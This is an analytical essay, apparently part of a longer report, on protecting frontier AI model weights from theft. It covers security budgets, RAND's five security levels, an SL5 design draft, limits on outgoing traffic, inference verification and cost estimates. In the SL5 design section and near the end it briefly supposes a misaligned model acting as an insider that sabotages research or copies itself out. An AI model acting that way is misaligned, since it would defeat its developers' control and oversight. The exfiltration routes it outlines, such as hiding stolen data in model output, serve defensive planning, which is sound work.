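Bitcoin has no court or bank to decide who owns which coins. Computers called miners compete to add payments to a shared ledger, and the version with the most computing work behind it counts as the true one. Anyone who can muster more computing power than all the honest miners can therefore rewrite recent payments and spend the same coins twice. Budish combined two conditions:

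1. Miners join until their pay only just covers their costs, so what the network pays them equals what its computing power costs to run.
2. An attack must cost more than it brings in, and an attacker has to match that computing power for as long as the attack lasts.

Together they mean that the network's running cost over the time an attack takes must be at least as large as the one-off gain from attacking, so the required spending rises in proportion to that gain. If an attack takes an hour and would bring in $1 million, the network has to spend roughly $1 million every hour, or nearly $9 billion a year, whether or not anyone attacks it.

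Part of this applies to model weights. A company has to pay for guards and monitoring all the time, while a thief needs to succeed only once and can keep the copy. A given model loses its appeal to thieves within a year or two, but a leading developer always has a newer one to protect. A foreign intelligence service also has little to fear from the courts of the country it steals from.

But the one-for-one link between defence and attack comes from Bitcoin's design, in which both sides use the same input. A company guarding model weights can choose measures that cost an attacker far more than they cost the company. One example is a limit on outgoing traffic, which doesn't get more expensive as the model becomes more valuable. Buildings and well-written software also keep protecting the company long after it has paid for them.

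The law still covers a large group of possible thieves. A domestic competitor that launched a service on stolen weights would risk lawsuits and prison sentences for its staff, and would have trouble hiding the theft. If the expected penalty were $1.5 billion, a $2 billion theft would be worth only $500 million to the competitor, and the owner's best budget in the contest would fall from $1.39 billion to about $450 million. Skaperdas and Vaidya (2025), in *Guns, Lawyers, and Markets*, argue that enforcing property rights is expensive even in rich countries with strong institutions, although economists often model it as costless. An AI company shares the cost of courts and police with other taxpayers, but it may have to pay for protection against a foreign state largely by itself unless its own government helps.

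### Why companies may spend too little

All these budgets are based only on what the owner would lose, not on the harm a thief could do to other people with the model. Economists call such harm an externality. The Council of Economic Advisers' *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (2018) concluded that externalities may rationally lead private firms to invest less in security than would be best for society.

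*Investing in Cybersecurity* describes an extension of the Gordon-Loeb model that counts everyone's losses, not only the company's. Suppose that theft of the $10 billion model would also do $30 billion of harm to outsiders. The loss, L, is then four times as large, but the best budget only slightly more than doubles, from $607 million to $1.31 billion, because each further cut in the risk costs more than the last. The larger budget reduces the chance of theft from 7 per cent to 3.5 per cent.

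Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, gives an example of harm that a company might hardly notice. A foreign state plants a backdoor in an AI system for use in a future war, and the company's profits are unaffected in peacetime. He adds that competition also leads to underspending, because a company that invests heavily in security while its rivals don't will fall behind them. If every dollar spent on security also costs the company a dollar in lost competitiveness, the best budget in the numerical example drops from $607 million to $400 million and the chance of theft rises to 10 per cent. If all the rivals adopted the same measures, none would fall behind and each could afford the full $607 million.

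Customers can't see how careful a company is, which makes it hard for them to reward the more careful ones. *Cyber Risk and Security Investment*, a model from the Bank of Canada, finds that firms underinvest for this reason, even though some try to signal their spending to attract clients.

Nevo grants that AI companies have strong incentives to protect their intellectual property. The example of the $10 billion asset supports this up to a point, since self-interest alone would lead the company to cut the risk from 50 per cent to 7 per cent. Counting the harm to outsiders would lower it by only a few more percentage points.

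Companies may even be spending too much from society's point of view. Much of the owner's $10 billion loss would be lost profit. If a competitor copied the model and sold the same service for less, its customers would gain some of what the owner lost, but the owner has no reason to consider their gain when deciding how much to spend on protection. This is the usual complaint about rent-seeking, in which both sides spend money competing for a prize without making it larger. The argument is weaker if we also consider the next model. Garfinkel and Skaperdas note that insecure property discourages innovation, and few investors would put up $1 billion for a model that anyone could copy on the day of its release.

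The reply about self-interest fails when a model is dangerous but no longer very profitable. In the last section, a company with one month of its lead remaining stood to lose only $200 million from a theft. On the same Gordon-Loeb curve, with a 50 per cent vulnerability, the company's best extra spending is zero. If the theft could still do $30 billion of harm to other people, society's best budget would be about $1.1 billion. A developer wouldn't dismantle its defences in the fifth month, since the next model needs them too, but it would have little reason to strengthen them to protect the old model. The same is largely true of a dangerous model that a company never sells.

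Companies' own plans gave Nevo some reason for doubt. When he wrote, Google DeepMind planned only SL2 protection, the second of RAND's five security levels, for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties. That level stops professional opportunists but not crime syndicates or insiders. OpenAI had not committed to any specific security measures, even for models that would make biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely.

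In the Bank of Canada's model, a regulator can correct the shortfall either by setting a minimum level of security or by making firms, not their clients, bear the cost of attacks. Making firms liable works less well for AI, because a company can't pay for damage that exceeds what it owns. A minimum standard doesn't have this problem, but whoever writes it has to know which measures stop which attackers.

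## What does it take to keep out a state's spies?

In 2024 RAND published a scale that matches security measures to the attackers they should stop. Officials, journalists and AI companies now use it as shorthand, so it matters how RAND arrived at the levels and how much protection it claims for each.

### How RAND built the scale

RAND relied mainly on interviews with 32 people. Fourteen worked at frontier AI companies, eight of them in security. Six were information-security specialists from government, six came from the security industry, four were independent AI experts who had once worked for frontier developers, and two specialised in insider threats. The work had four steps:

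1. RAND sorted attacks into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, by the money, skill, staff and existing access behind them. Each class can do everything the class below it can.
2. It collected ways of stealing weights. An attack stayed on the list if someone had used it in the real world, if most of the experts who commented thought it likely to emerge, or if several experts vouched for cases that never became public. That left 38.
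3. Experts scored each attack from 1 to 5 for each class, according to how likely a single operation was to succeed against an average technology company with basic security.
4. RAND then put each defence in the lowest security level whose attackers could carry out the attack it stops, meaning that they scored above 1.

The 38 attacks fall into nine categories. Four are what most people mean by hacking: running unauthorised code, misusing someone's credentials, breaking the access-control system, and bypassing it, for instance through a less well-guarded copy. A fifth covers attacks specific to AI, including distillation. The other four are gaining access to data or networks that seem out of reach, entering a site physically (anything from planting a device to a military takeover), compromising a supplier, and human intelligence, which includes bribery, extortion and having a spy apply for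 a job.

Experts largely agreed about ordinary hacking but gave very different answers about suppliers, spies and physical entry. Eight of the 38 attacks are probably infeasible for OC1 to OC3 but feasible for states. A company that has only worried about criminals has had no reason to prepare for those eight.

### The five levels

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | OC1: amateurs | Hobbyist hackers, untargeted mass attacks |
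| SL2 | OC2: professionals looking for easy targets | Skilled individuals, capable groups making a moderate effort |
| SL3 | OC3: crime syndicates and insiders | Famous criminal hacking groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| SL4 | OC4: routine state operations | Leading state agencies, which can mount more than 100 such operations a year |
| SL5 | OC5: top-priority state operations | The handful that the most capable states care about most |

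The OC classes describe operations, not the organisations that run them. The same intelligence service could run an OC4 operation against one company and an OC5 operation against another, so the level of security a company needs depends partly on how much a state wants its models.

SL1 consists mostly of measures any well-run office has, such as commercial security software, regular updates and a second login check. SL2 requires the same measures without gaps. The company keeps weights only on servers, tracks every copy, stores encryption keys in a dedicated system and pays outsiders to test its defences. SL2's threat model excludes insiders, whom RAND calls one of the biggest risks for a system at that level.

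At SL3 the company assumes that the attacker already has an advantage, perhaps a software flaw nobody else knows about or a job at the company. It gives fewer people access to the weights, and only through a narrow software interface that makes them hard to copy. Sensitive actions need more than one person's approval. The company also checks its whole supply chain, including its air conditioners, and keeps two independent layers of security so that a single failure doesn't let an attacker steal the weights.

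SL4 requires a company to stop relying on software at critical points. Hardware limits how fast data can leave, and confidential computing keeps weights encrypted except inside a protected part of the chip that uses them. The company must also vet its investors, occasionally test its employees' integrity, give its security team the authority to refuse compromises on security, and maintain four independent layers of defense.

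SL5 needs eight. Outside production use, the weights are kept on a network with no outside connection. The model takes the same time to produce every answer, so that response times reveal nothing, and hardware and software come only from the company itself or from extremely reliable suppliers. Executives and people who handle sensitive material get personal protection. In 2024 RAND judged SL5 impossible to achieve at the time, and thought reaching it would probably take help from the national security community.

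### How much the levels promise

The definitions are more hedged at the higher security levels. An SL3 system "can likely thwart" its attackers, whereas an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most of its own. The experts RAND interviewed also disagreed most about the highest levels. Some thought SL3 measures would be enough against everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. The most controversial measures were those that most affect productivity and company culture, perhaps partly because many of the experts would have to work under them.

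The scores are rough. Most experts commented on a minority of the attacks, and RAND describes the results as a "center of mass" of opinion, not an average. It also warns that the scores may understate the threat, partly because many attacks never become public.

A score also describes one operation, and a state can try again. If a company's defences stop four out of five attempts by a given class of attacker, which sounds like "most", the chance that at least one of ten independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.8^10, or 89 per cent. If they stop nineteen out of twenty, it is still 40 per cent.

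There is also no example of SL5 to learn from. The nearest comparison is probably the protection the US government requires for top-secret information, which is part of RAND's SL5 benchmark. But governments lose secrets too. On 4 December 2026 the New York Times reported that hackers tied to China were suspected of using an AI-driven tool called Artex to breach networks at several US agencies, including sensitive ones used by the CIA and FBI. Reuters could not verify the report, according to The Jerusalem Post's *China-tied hackers use AI tool in CIA, FBI breaches*, and China has historically denied allegations of cyberespionage.

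The scale almost entirely leaves out attacks by the government of the country where a company operates. RAND mostly assumes that a foreign state is trying to copy the weights in secret, though it warns that companies will find security much harder in countries whose intelligence services operate against domestic targets.

### A design for the top level

RAND's benchmark for SL5 lists what a company should have. In a draft for the SL5 Task Force, Thiergart and colleagues try to turn that list into something engineers could build. The task force is a non-profit founded in March 2025 that includes security staff from AI companies, government specialists and data-centre operators. It wants companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to do so.

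The draft assumes an attack comparable to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art, working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. Over four years, the full budget is $250,000 per person per year, which would do little more than pay the team. It excludes the state's existing infrastructure and access, built up over decades. In the contest model from the last section, a thief paying full price would spend $1 billion if the theft would bring it about $4.6 billion and cost the owner $10 billion. Such an attacker seems plausible for a leading model.

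The air-gapped network at the centre of the design may span several sites, including remote offices. Each link between sites passes through two encryption devices from different suppliers, so a flaw in one device doesn't expose the traffic.

This network contains weight enclaves, which hold the most sensitive models. Each enclave must fit in a single facility. Only systems that need the weights run there, whether to train a model, answer queries or study how the model works inside. These systems run only code that the company has tested and cryptographically signed. AI systems that carry out experiments work outside the enclaves in confined environments. Thiergart and colleagues treat a misaligned model as a kind of insider that might sabotage research or copy itself out, but they leave measures aimed at this danger to later versions.

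The buildings follow the US intelligence community's construction rules for rooms that hold secrets. All hardware on the network, and every place where staff can use it, must be inside a "Red Zone". Racks that process protected models have their own shielding, in addition to the building's.

Chips are harder to secure than buildings. In an ordinary server the main processor can often read the memory of the attached AI chips, so an attacker who takes over the server can reach the weights. Thiergart and colleagues want AI chips that can block access from the server, decrypt data only internally, encrypt what they send to one another and resist physical tampering. Chips on the market don't do all of this. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, memory isolation still depends on a protected part of the main processor, and commercial designs generally aren't built to withstand an attacker with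 physical access. An attacker could also combine several permitted operations to get data out. The features take years to develop, so AI companies need to influence chip designs long before they need the chips.

Under the draft, only staff with the highest of five clearances may enter a Red Zone unescorted, and even they may not work alone with the protected material, a rule known as two-person integrity. Two people must also authorise critical operations on protected models. A spy who has bribed one engineer must therefore bribe or deceive another, and someone might report each attempt.

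The draft leaves three large questions open. One, raised in the first section, is whether private vetting is good enough. Another is how to protect the models from attacks that could be hidden in training data and other outside material, which the company itself brings across the air gap. Nobody knows how to detect such attacks reliably. Thiergart and colleagues would isolate new data until automated checks and human reviewers have passed it, but they concede that the best available measures are insufficient against sophisticated adversaries.

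The third question is whether long-distance links can be secured against a state. If they can't, large transfers between enclaves have to travel on encrypted drives, and training one model across several sites becomes very difficult. One speculative idea in the draft is for each site to train separately and exchange updates by courier once a day.

### Why a limit on outgoing traffic works

As the first section showed, a cap on outgoing traffic can increase the time needed to steal a two-terabyte file from minutes to months. How tight the cap can be depends on how much legitimate traffic has to use the same link. The table compares the time needed to copy the file with the amount of ordinary text the link could carry at 20 bits per token, which is enough to pick one item from a vocabulary of a million.

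| Limit on outgoing traffic | Time to copy two terabytes | Text the link could carry per day |
|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 27 minutes | 43 trillion tokens |
| 100 megabits per second | 44 hours | 430 billion tokens |
| 1 megabit per second | 6 months | 4.3 billion tokens |
| 100 kilobits per second | 5 years | 430 million tokens |

A thousand researchers who each read 100,000 tokens of answers a day need a total of only 100 million tokens a day, which the slowest link in the table could easily carry. A thief would need five years to copy the model over the same link. If replacement costs halve every eight months, matching a $1 billion model would by then cost about $5.5 million, so there would be little reason to steal it.

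However, a thief can use an imperfect copy. Storing each number with a quarter of the digits shrinks the file to a quarter of its size, usually with some loss of quality, and cuts the time needed to steal it from six months to under seven weeks. The company should base its limit on the smallest useful copy.

The bigger difficulty is that the limit has to rise with legitimate traffic. If AI systems did much of the company's research and drew 100 billion tokens a day from an enclave, the link would need about 23 megabits per second, and a thief who used all of that bandwidth could copy the file in eight days. A public service sending out a trillion tokens a day would need ten times as much bandwidth, and a thief could copy the file in 19 hours. This probably explains why RAND's experts argued so heatedly about such limits. Some called them incredibly useful and compatible with normal work,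 while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate use. The first view could be right for a closed research site and the second for a popular chatbot.

A thief could not use the whole link for long, because customers would stop getting answers. A careful thief might hide pieces of the file in what looks like ordinary output. If these pieces made up 1 per cent of the traffic from the trillion-token service, copying the file would take 80 days.

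Inference verification is meant to make it harder to hide stolen data in a model's outputs. (Inference means running a trained model to get answers.) A separate system checks that the outputs leaving the building came from the model's weights, given the question asked. Models choose their words partly at random, so the check can't require one exact answer, and a thief would still have a little room to hide data. But if the checks cut the hidden share of the output from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent, stealing the copy would take over two years instead of 80 days.

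Anthropic reported in October 2026 that it had built a prototype that works on its live service and checks that outputs come from a specific set of weights. While developing it, Anthropic began cryptographically signing all its internal token traffic, which has already exposed one rare and harmless fault. Anthropic presents the work as a way to guarantee that nobody has altered the stream of outputs, but it would also slow covert copying.

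### A data centre that only runs models

A finished model is easier to secure than a research laboratory, where people constantly change the code. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) proposes SL5 facilities that only run trained models. The design divides the system into strictly separated parts and connects them with data diodes, which let data travel in only one direction, so a channel for incoming questions can't carry anything out. Engineers would use formal methods to prove mathematically that the most critical components behave as specified. Such proofs are practical only for small components, so the design leaves out every feature that isn't essential.

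RAND says that proven technologies are enough to build such a centre today, although two years earlier it had judged SL5 out of reach. The earlier judgement covered a much wider task, including research and serving the public over the internet, and the new design gives up most of that. Its software is fixed, its connections are limited and few people may enter, so RAND recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. RAND recommends detailed design and prototyping next, so its claim that the centres can be built still rests on engineering judgement. A company could use one to protect a model that a government relies on, but could hardly develop the next model there.

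### Separate levels for ideas

A traffic limit does almost nothing to protect algorithmic insights, because someone can pass one on in a single sentence. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore define five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, against the same five classes of attacker. These levels supplement protection for weights rather than replace it, partly because anyone who steals a model's weights can learn something about the methods behind it. A company can choose different levels for the two, such as level 4 for weights and level 2 for insights if it thinks spies are more likely to go after the weights.

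The first two insight levels are ordinary good practice and hardly affect daily work. ISL3 adds formal rules for classifying information, a programme to detect insider threats, separation between parts of the network and checks on suppliers. At ISL4 and ISL5, a company would need to isolate and shield the facilities for each compartment, vet staff to government standards and restrict researchers' travel and communications. Compartments get stricter at each level from ISL2 upwards, so that fewer people know a whole secret and fewer devices hold it.

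States have less of an advantage in stealing ideas. The specialists Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted rated human intelligence as highly feasible for every class of attacker, from amateurs up, because overhearing careless talk at a conference or a party takes no special resources. RAND's ranking of attackers by budget is therefore a worse guide to who will get hold of an idea than to who will get hold of a file. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe what each level of protection would require, but leave companies to weigh the trade-offs and decide which insights deserve which level.

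### Where OpenAI and Anthropic stand

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that Anthropic and OpenAI are at or just below SL3, citing two people familiar with the matter. Reuters could not verify the report, according to The Jerusalem Post. Brianna Rosen, who once worked for the White House's National Security Council and has examined how both companies protect themselves, told the Financial Times that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) reports that she said improvement would require isolating systems from outside networks, controlling supply chains more tightly and restricting what employees can see. RAND places isolation in its top two levels, but its SL3 already includes securing the supply chain and reducing the number of people with access to the weights.

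Anthropic disputed the assessments, saying that RAND had carried them out without access to its internal systems (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). The objection has some merit, because outsiders can't see every control and Anthropic removes details from its public security plans to avoid helping attackers. But outsiders can't see every weakness either, so the lack of access could have made the rating too high as easily as too low.

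Anthropic said in a risk report that its security was not good enough for models at least as capable as Claude Opus 4, and that no frontier developer met the necessary standard. The report was published on 14 August and covered the period to 15 July, according to Faisal's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (The Next Web, 2026). In it, Anthropic put sophisticated insiders and states using chains of previously unknown software flaws outside the scope of its current safeguards.

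The exclusion of sophisticated insiders matters to the dispute about SL3. Anthropic says that its own safety level, ASL-3, aims to protect weights against "most attackers". ASL-3 is easily confused with RAND's SL3, which is supposed to stop insiders as well as criminal gangs. A company could meet ASL-3 and still fall short of SL3, depending on how sophisticated an insider RAND has in mind. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), ai.rud.is' commentary on the cybersecurity parts, notes a related gap in Anthropic's after-the-fact monitoring, which still did not cover all employees or all use of sensitive computing clusters.

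There is less public evidence about OpenAI. *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (CBS News, 2026) reports that researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian security firm, broke into the company in September 2026 with the help of an Anthropic model. Breaking in is not the same as stealing model weights, which at SL3 should sit on dedicated devices behind a second layer of security. The case is more worrying for RAND's scale than for any one company. In 2024 RAND scored what attackers could do and warned that its assessment might change. If a few people with a commercial model can now do what once took a well-funded group, a company could drop a security level without changing its defences.

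Reaching the higher levels will take Anthropic some time. In May 2026 it doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. By October it had built prototype environments for its main kinds of work under extreme security, mostly to learn how much they would reduce productivity. It had not built matching physical security. Anthropic plans to move some inference into isolated environments soon, and aims to complete a strong majority of a long list of security improvements by July 2027.

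Anthropic also thinks it plausible that, as soon as early 2027, its systems could fully automate the work of large, top-tier research teams, including those working on AI. Thiergart and colleagues designed their draft standard mainly for companies approaching that point, and they aim to have the protection ready in 2028 or 2029. If both dates hold, such models will exist for at least a year before anyone can guard them at SL5.

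## What would that protection cost in money and speed?

Nobody has built an SL5 site for frontier AI, so there are no actual costs to report. The published evidence consists of one very rough figure for a government programme, one company's guess at its staffing, and some careful estimates of what data centres cost without special protection. Together, these suggest that walls, shielding and guards would be expensive, but would probably cost less than the work lost to security.

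### The published figures

Nevo gives the largest estimate. He wants the US government to run a feasibility study, build small pilot sites, and then build full-scale SL5 facilities with private partners. The government would own the facilities, much as it owns the Department of Energy's national laboratories. He writes that the full-scale stage would need "tens of billions in funding". He gives no breakdown or method, and his plan leaves the construction requirements to the feasibility study, so the figure is an order-of-magnitude estimate at best.

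It is also unclear how much of that money would pay for security, because ordinary AI data centres already cost tens of billions. Epoch AI estimates that a typical American site with one gigawatt of computing equipment costs about $8.5 billion a year. To convert purchase prices into yearly costs, including wear and investors' expected return, it multiplies them by 0.24 for servers and networks and 0.13 for buildings. If the building costs $10 billion, a round assumption, that is $1.3 billion a year. Electricity comes to about $0.6 billion at Epoch AI's price and usage rates. Nearly all of the remaining $6.6 billion must then be for servers and networks, which implies a purchase price of about $27 billion. The whole site would cost some $37 billion before any added security, so Nevo's "tens of billions" could be mostly for chips.

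The yearly figure rises to $13 billion if the chips last three years and falls to $7 billion if they last seven. That $6 billion difference is more than four times the yearly cost of the building.

In the May 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic expected the ASL-3 security standard to require "roughly 5-10% of employees" to work on security or something close to it. This is the closest figure to a company's own security budget. ASL-3 isn't meant to stop a determined state, so keeping one out would take at least that share of staff.

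A company with 5,000 employees would need 250 to 500 people to meet it. If each costs $500,000 a year in pay and overheads, the total would be $125 million to $250 million a year. Anthropic spent about that much on computing every one to two and a half days in the third quarter of 2026.

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July relies less on fixed safety levels and more on arguments that the risks are low. For AI that could automate research, Anthropic plans "moonshot R&D for security" against the world's best-resourced attackers. It recommends that the whole industry reach roughly SL4 at that point, but says it can't commit to doing so alone while its rivals don't. The plan describes what the security work should achieve, so it's hard to estimate how many staff it would need.

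### The price of opening late

Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), of the Carnegie Endowment, a US foreign-policy institute, estimated in *The Compute Coalition* how delay affects the value of a 100-megawatt American data centre over twelve years. They were considering delays from permits and grid connections, but an equally long delay caused by security measures would cost the same.

| Change | Loss in value, 100-megawatt site |
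|---|---|
| Opens 3 months late | $178 million |
| Opens 6 months late | $353 million |
| Opens 1 year late | $543 million |
| Opens 18 months late | $877 million |
| Electricity price doubles | $441 million |

A year's delay would cost around 5.5 per cent of the site's lifetime value of about $10 billion. That loss looks small beside the nearly $200 million a month the site would bring in at full capacity, because a delay mostly postpones revenue and because the chips, the most expensive part, usually arrive at the end of construction. Phillips-Robins and colleagues call their conclusions tentative, since much of the relevant information is proprietary, and they trust the trends more than any single figure.

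If losses from delay grow in proportion to the size of the site, opening a one-gigawatt centre six months late costs about $3.5 billion, more than a third of the assumed price of the building. A developer would therefore lose less by paying a third more for a secure building that opens on time than by getting the security free and opening six months late.

Delay can also weaken security by changing where companies build. In the Carnegie model, the United States is one of the two most attractive of ten countries, but a one-year delay drops it to fifth, behind the United Arab Emirates, Finland, Canada and India. Slow accreditation at home could therefore send new sites abroad. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, an Institute for AI Policy and Strategy study that draws on 21 security experts, already predicts that many data centres will be built outside the West, where they will be especially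 vulnerable.

### The price of working slowly

Once a secure site is open, its rules affect research every day. In a talk more than a year before the SL5 Task Force's draft standard, the group's co-lead Lisa Thiergart said the extreme compartmentalisation typical of secret US programmes would bring "prohibitive productivity costs" to an industry that has to keep innovating (Thiergart, 2025, *Security*).

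Dividing 1,000 researchers into ten sealed compartments of 100 cuts the number of pairs who can compare notes from about 500,000 to about 50,000. Most of the separated pairs would never have had a conversation that mattered. But managers have to decide in advance which conversations to allow, and useful combinations of ideas are often ones that nobody expected.

Vetting delays people before they can start protected work. Thiergart called US clearance procedures too slow to be workable for AI companies. If a researcher stays for three years and waits six months for permission, the company loses a sixth of the time that person could have spent on its most important projects, although the researcher can do less sensitive work in the meantime.

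Many researchers could not get a normal clearance. US clearances are generally for citizens, and Thiergart said that an extremely high proportion of the industry's technical staff are not citizens and that some may be irreplaceable. Her evidence is informal, and her only figure is an impression that around 70 per cent of xAI's technical staff are East Asian, which does not show how many are US citizens. Still, a company that dismissed everyone who couldn't get a clearance might lose more know-how in a month than spies would take in a year, and some of them would join its competitors.

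Thiergart thinks it would be extremely hard to move all the engineers next to a data centre in the desert, because none of them want to go. If they stay in the city, every secure office there needs its own shielding, guards and encrypted link to the data centre.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect security to conflict with productivity more at insight levels 4 and 5 than at the matching levels for weights, because protecting ideas requires broader restrictions on daily work.

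A limit on training across several sites could slow a company down more than any other rule. If a company has three equal sites and can't trust the links between them, its largest training run has to fit on a third of its chips. The computing used for the largest runs is growing fivefold a year, so this sets the company back by about eight months. A company whose largest run fits inside one site isn't delayed.

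In December 2026, Brianna Rosen urged Anthropic and OpenAI to make security improvements but did not estimate their cost. Most of them, such as isolating systems, would slow the companies down more than they would add to their expenses.

### An estimate for a one-gigawatt site

These figures allow a rough estimate for a developer that uses a one-gigawatt site mainly for research, starting with the ordinary cost of that research. The site costs $8.5 billion a year. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on national AI capability, puts chips at half to two-thirds of the cost of developing a model and research staff at a quarter to a half. Applied to $6.6 billion of computing equipment, those shares imply that researchers cost between $2.5 billion and $6.6 billion a year. Assuming $3.5 billion for researchers, the total is $12 billion a year.

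Four kinds of cost come on top of that:

1. The building. The premium for shielding, guarded entrances and separate power and network systems applies to the assumed $10 billion building, at Epoch AI's rate of 0.13 a year.
2. Security staff, at $500,000 each. The low case is the 5 per cent share from Anthropic's policy for a company of 5,000.
3. Late opening, at ten times the Carnegie losses, spread over the years at the same 0.13.
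4. Research slowdown. A slowdown of 20 per cent means that a year's spending buys the progress that 80 per cent of it would have bought without the restrictions. The cost is 20 per cent of $12 billion.

| Yearly cost | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building premium | 10%: $0.13bn | 50%: $0.65bn | 200%: $2.6bn |
| Security staff | 250 people: $0.13bn | 1,000 people: $0.5bn | 2,500 people: $1.25bn |
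| Late opening | none | 6 months: $0.46bn | 18 months: $1.1bn |
| Research slowdown | 5%: $0.6bn | 20%: $2.4bn | 50%: $6bn |
| Total | $0.9bn | $4bn | $11bn |
| Slowdown's share of total | 70% | 60% | 55% |

The percentages and head counts are assumptions, and the slowdown is the least certain of them. Anthropic's prototype secure environments may produce the first measurements.

Slowdown is the largest cost in all three cases. In the middle case it exceeds the other three combined unless the slowdown is below about 13 per cent. This is because a building premium applies only to a $10 billion building, whereas a slowdown applies to everything the company spends on research, including chips. *Sovereign by necessity?* cites an estimate that the cost of the final training run has grown 3.5-fold a year since 2020. If research budgets keep growing at a similar rate, a thousand security staff will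 soon be a minor expense, but the loss from a 20 per cent slowdown will grow with the budget.

The estimate assumes that a slowdown wastes chips as well as researchers' time. If the chips keep running useful experiments while researchers wait for approvals, only the researchers' time is lost, which costs 20 per cent of $3.5 billion, or $0.7 billion. The middle total then falls to about $2.3 billion, and the slowdown costs hardly more than the building premium. How close a real laboratory is to this case depends on how often its chips sit idle because researchers are not ready to use them.

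In other respects the estimate is too low. It values wasted chip time at the purchase price of the chips, but the Carnegie revenue figure implies that a one-gigawatt site could earn nearly $24 billion a year by renting out its capacity. At that rate, wasting 20 per cent of the chips' time would cost about $4.8 billion a year. The estimate also leaves out the extra cost of the security features that SL5 requires in chips. If these added 10 per cent to the price of computing equipment, they would cost as much as a 50 per cent premium on the building.

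The table also leaves out lost sales, because the site in the example does research. Thiergart listed as an open question whether a company at SL5 could run models for users at all. If it couldn't, a developer that depends on customers would face a loss far bigger than anything in the table.

Money is also a poor measure of how a slowdown affects a company's lead over its rivals. A company that works 20 per cent more slowly than its rivals loses 2.4 months a year, so a six-month lead lasts two and a half years. With a 5 per cent slowdown, the lead lasts ten years. With a 50 per cent slowdown, the company would pay $11 billion a year to protect its lead from theft and still lose it to rivals in one year.

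The middle total of $4 billion is more than six times the $607 million justified in the earlier example for protecting a $10 billion asset. The comparison is a little unfair because a site protects a series of models and the methods behind them. But it shows why a company looking only at its own losses may decide that SL5 isn't worth the price.

### How other guarded goods compare

Gold is cheap to guard. BullionVault, an online dealer that stores metal for its customers, charges 0.12 per cent of the gold's value a year, including insurance. Protecting secrets and weapons takes a much larger share. The latest total published by the Information Security Oversight Office, which oversees the US government's classification system, was about $18 billion for 2017, or about 3 per cent of the defence budget. In 2023, security at the sites where the United States builds and maintains its nuclear warheads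 cost nearly $0.9 billion, out of a weapons budget of about $17 billion.

| What is guarded | Yearly security spending | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Gold in a commercial vault | Storage fee | 0.12% of its value |
| US classified information | About $18bn | About 3% of the defence budget |
| US nuclear weapons sites | Nearly $0.9bn | About 5% of the weapons budget |
| One-gigawatt AI site, building premium and staff only | $0.3bn to $3.9bn, middle $1.15bn | 2% to 32% of the research budget, middle 10% |

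The AI row leaves out late opening and slowdown because the official totals count outlays such as guards, vetting and secure computers, not lost work. On this basis, the low and middle cases are close to what the US government already pays, but the high case would be far outside its experience. The first share is a percentage of the gold's value, while the others are percentages of a yearly budget, which does not measure what a nuclear arsenal is worth to its owner.

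Gold costs so little to protect because nobody needs to use it. It can sit in a vault for decades, the same guards can watch one tonne or a hundred, and an insurer will cover any losses. A company could protect model weights almost as cheaply by keeping them on a drive in a vault, but then it couldn't use them. Most of the cost of securing weights comes from letting hundreds of people and thousands of chips use them while keeping everyone else out.

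A large budget doesn't guarantee security. In July 2012 three peace activists, one of them an 82-year-old nun, cut through the fences at the Y-12 nuclear plant in Tennessee and reached the building that stores its bomb-grade uranium.

### Could better design make it cheaper?

Much of the estimate assumes that a company adds restrictions to the way it works now, but starting from a different design could cost less. IAPS argues that building security in from the start is simpler and cheaper than adding it later, and sometimes the only option. The Carnegie figures suggest that delaying a new site costs less than shutting down a running one. Opening a new one-gigawatt site three months late costs about $1.8 billion, mostly by postponing revenue. Closing a running site for three months to refit it would forgo nearly $6 billion while its chips went out of date.

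Simpler systems would also cost less to guard. Thiergart wants developers to radically simplify the software they use to train models, because every extra component gives an attacker another way in. *AI Security Priorities* proposes dedicated hardware modules that protect the weights even when the surrounding system isn't trustworthy. A company could then relax some rules for people who work near the modules but cannot open them.

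Software is the hardest part to simplify. According to Nevo, leading laboratories can have codebases of up to billions of lines, too many for anyone to check by hand. He wants DARPA, the US defence research agency, to expand its work on automatically rewriting insecure code and on formal verification, a method of mathematical proof that so far works only for small components. AI systems that write code and proofs should make both cheaper.

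The largest saving might come from verifying only the single gateway between a company's protected site and its offices. If the company could prove that the gateway lets out only what the rules permit, researchers could keep working at ordinary desks and laptops, alongside their colleagues, on the office side. The rest of the office software would not have to be correct to protect the weights. The gateway would do less to protect ideas, because researchers would still know them when they went home. Attackers will have the same tools, and Nevo expects them to adopt new ones sooner, since defenders have to test and approve a tool before they use it.

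Automating research could reduce the cost of protection more than any building design. Anthropic's policy of July 2026 describes a point when its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. AI models doing research don't need visas or homes near the site, and thousands of them could share results inside one protected network without telling outsiders. If that cut the slowdown in the middle case from 20 per cent to 5 per cent, the total would fall from $4 billion to $2.2 billion, and the building premium would narrowly become the largest item. The saving would be smaller if developers didn't trust their models and had to contain them as possible insider threats.

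A government could lower the cost by letting companies build faster in return for better security. Thiergart suggests cheaper power, or exemptions from building regulations, for companies that reach a given security level. In the Carnegie model, an exemption that let a one-gigawatt site open six months sooner would be worth about $3.5 billion, or roughly 70 per cent of the $5 billion that security adds to the price of the building in the middle case.

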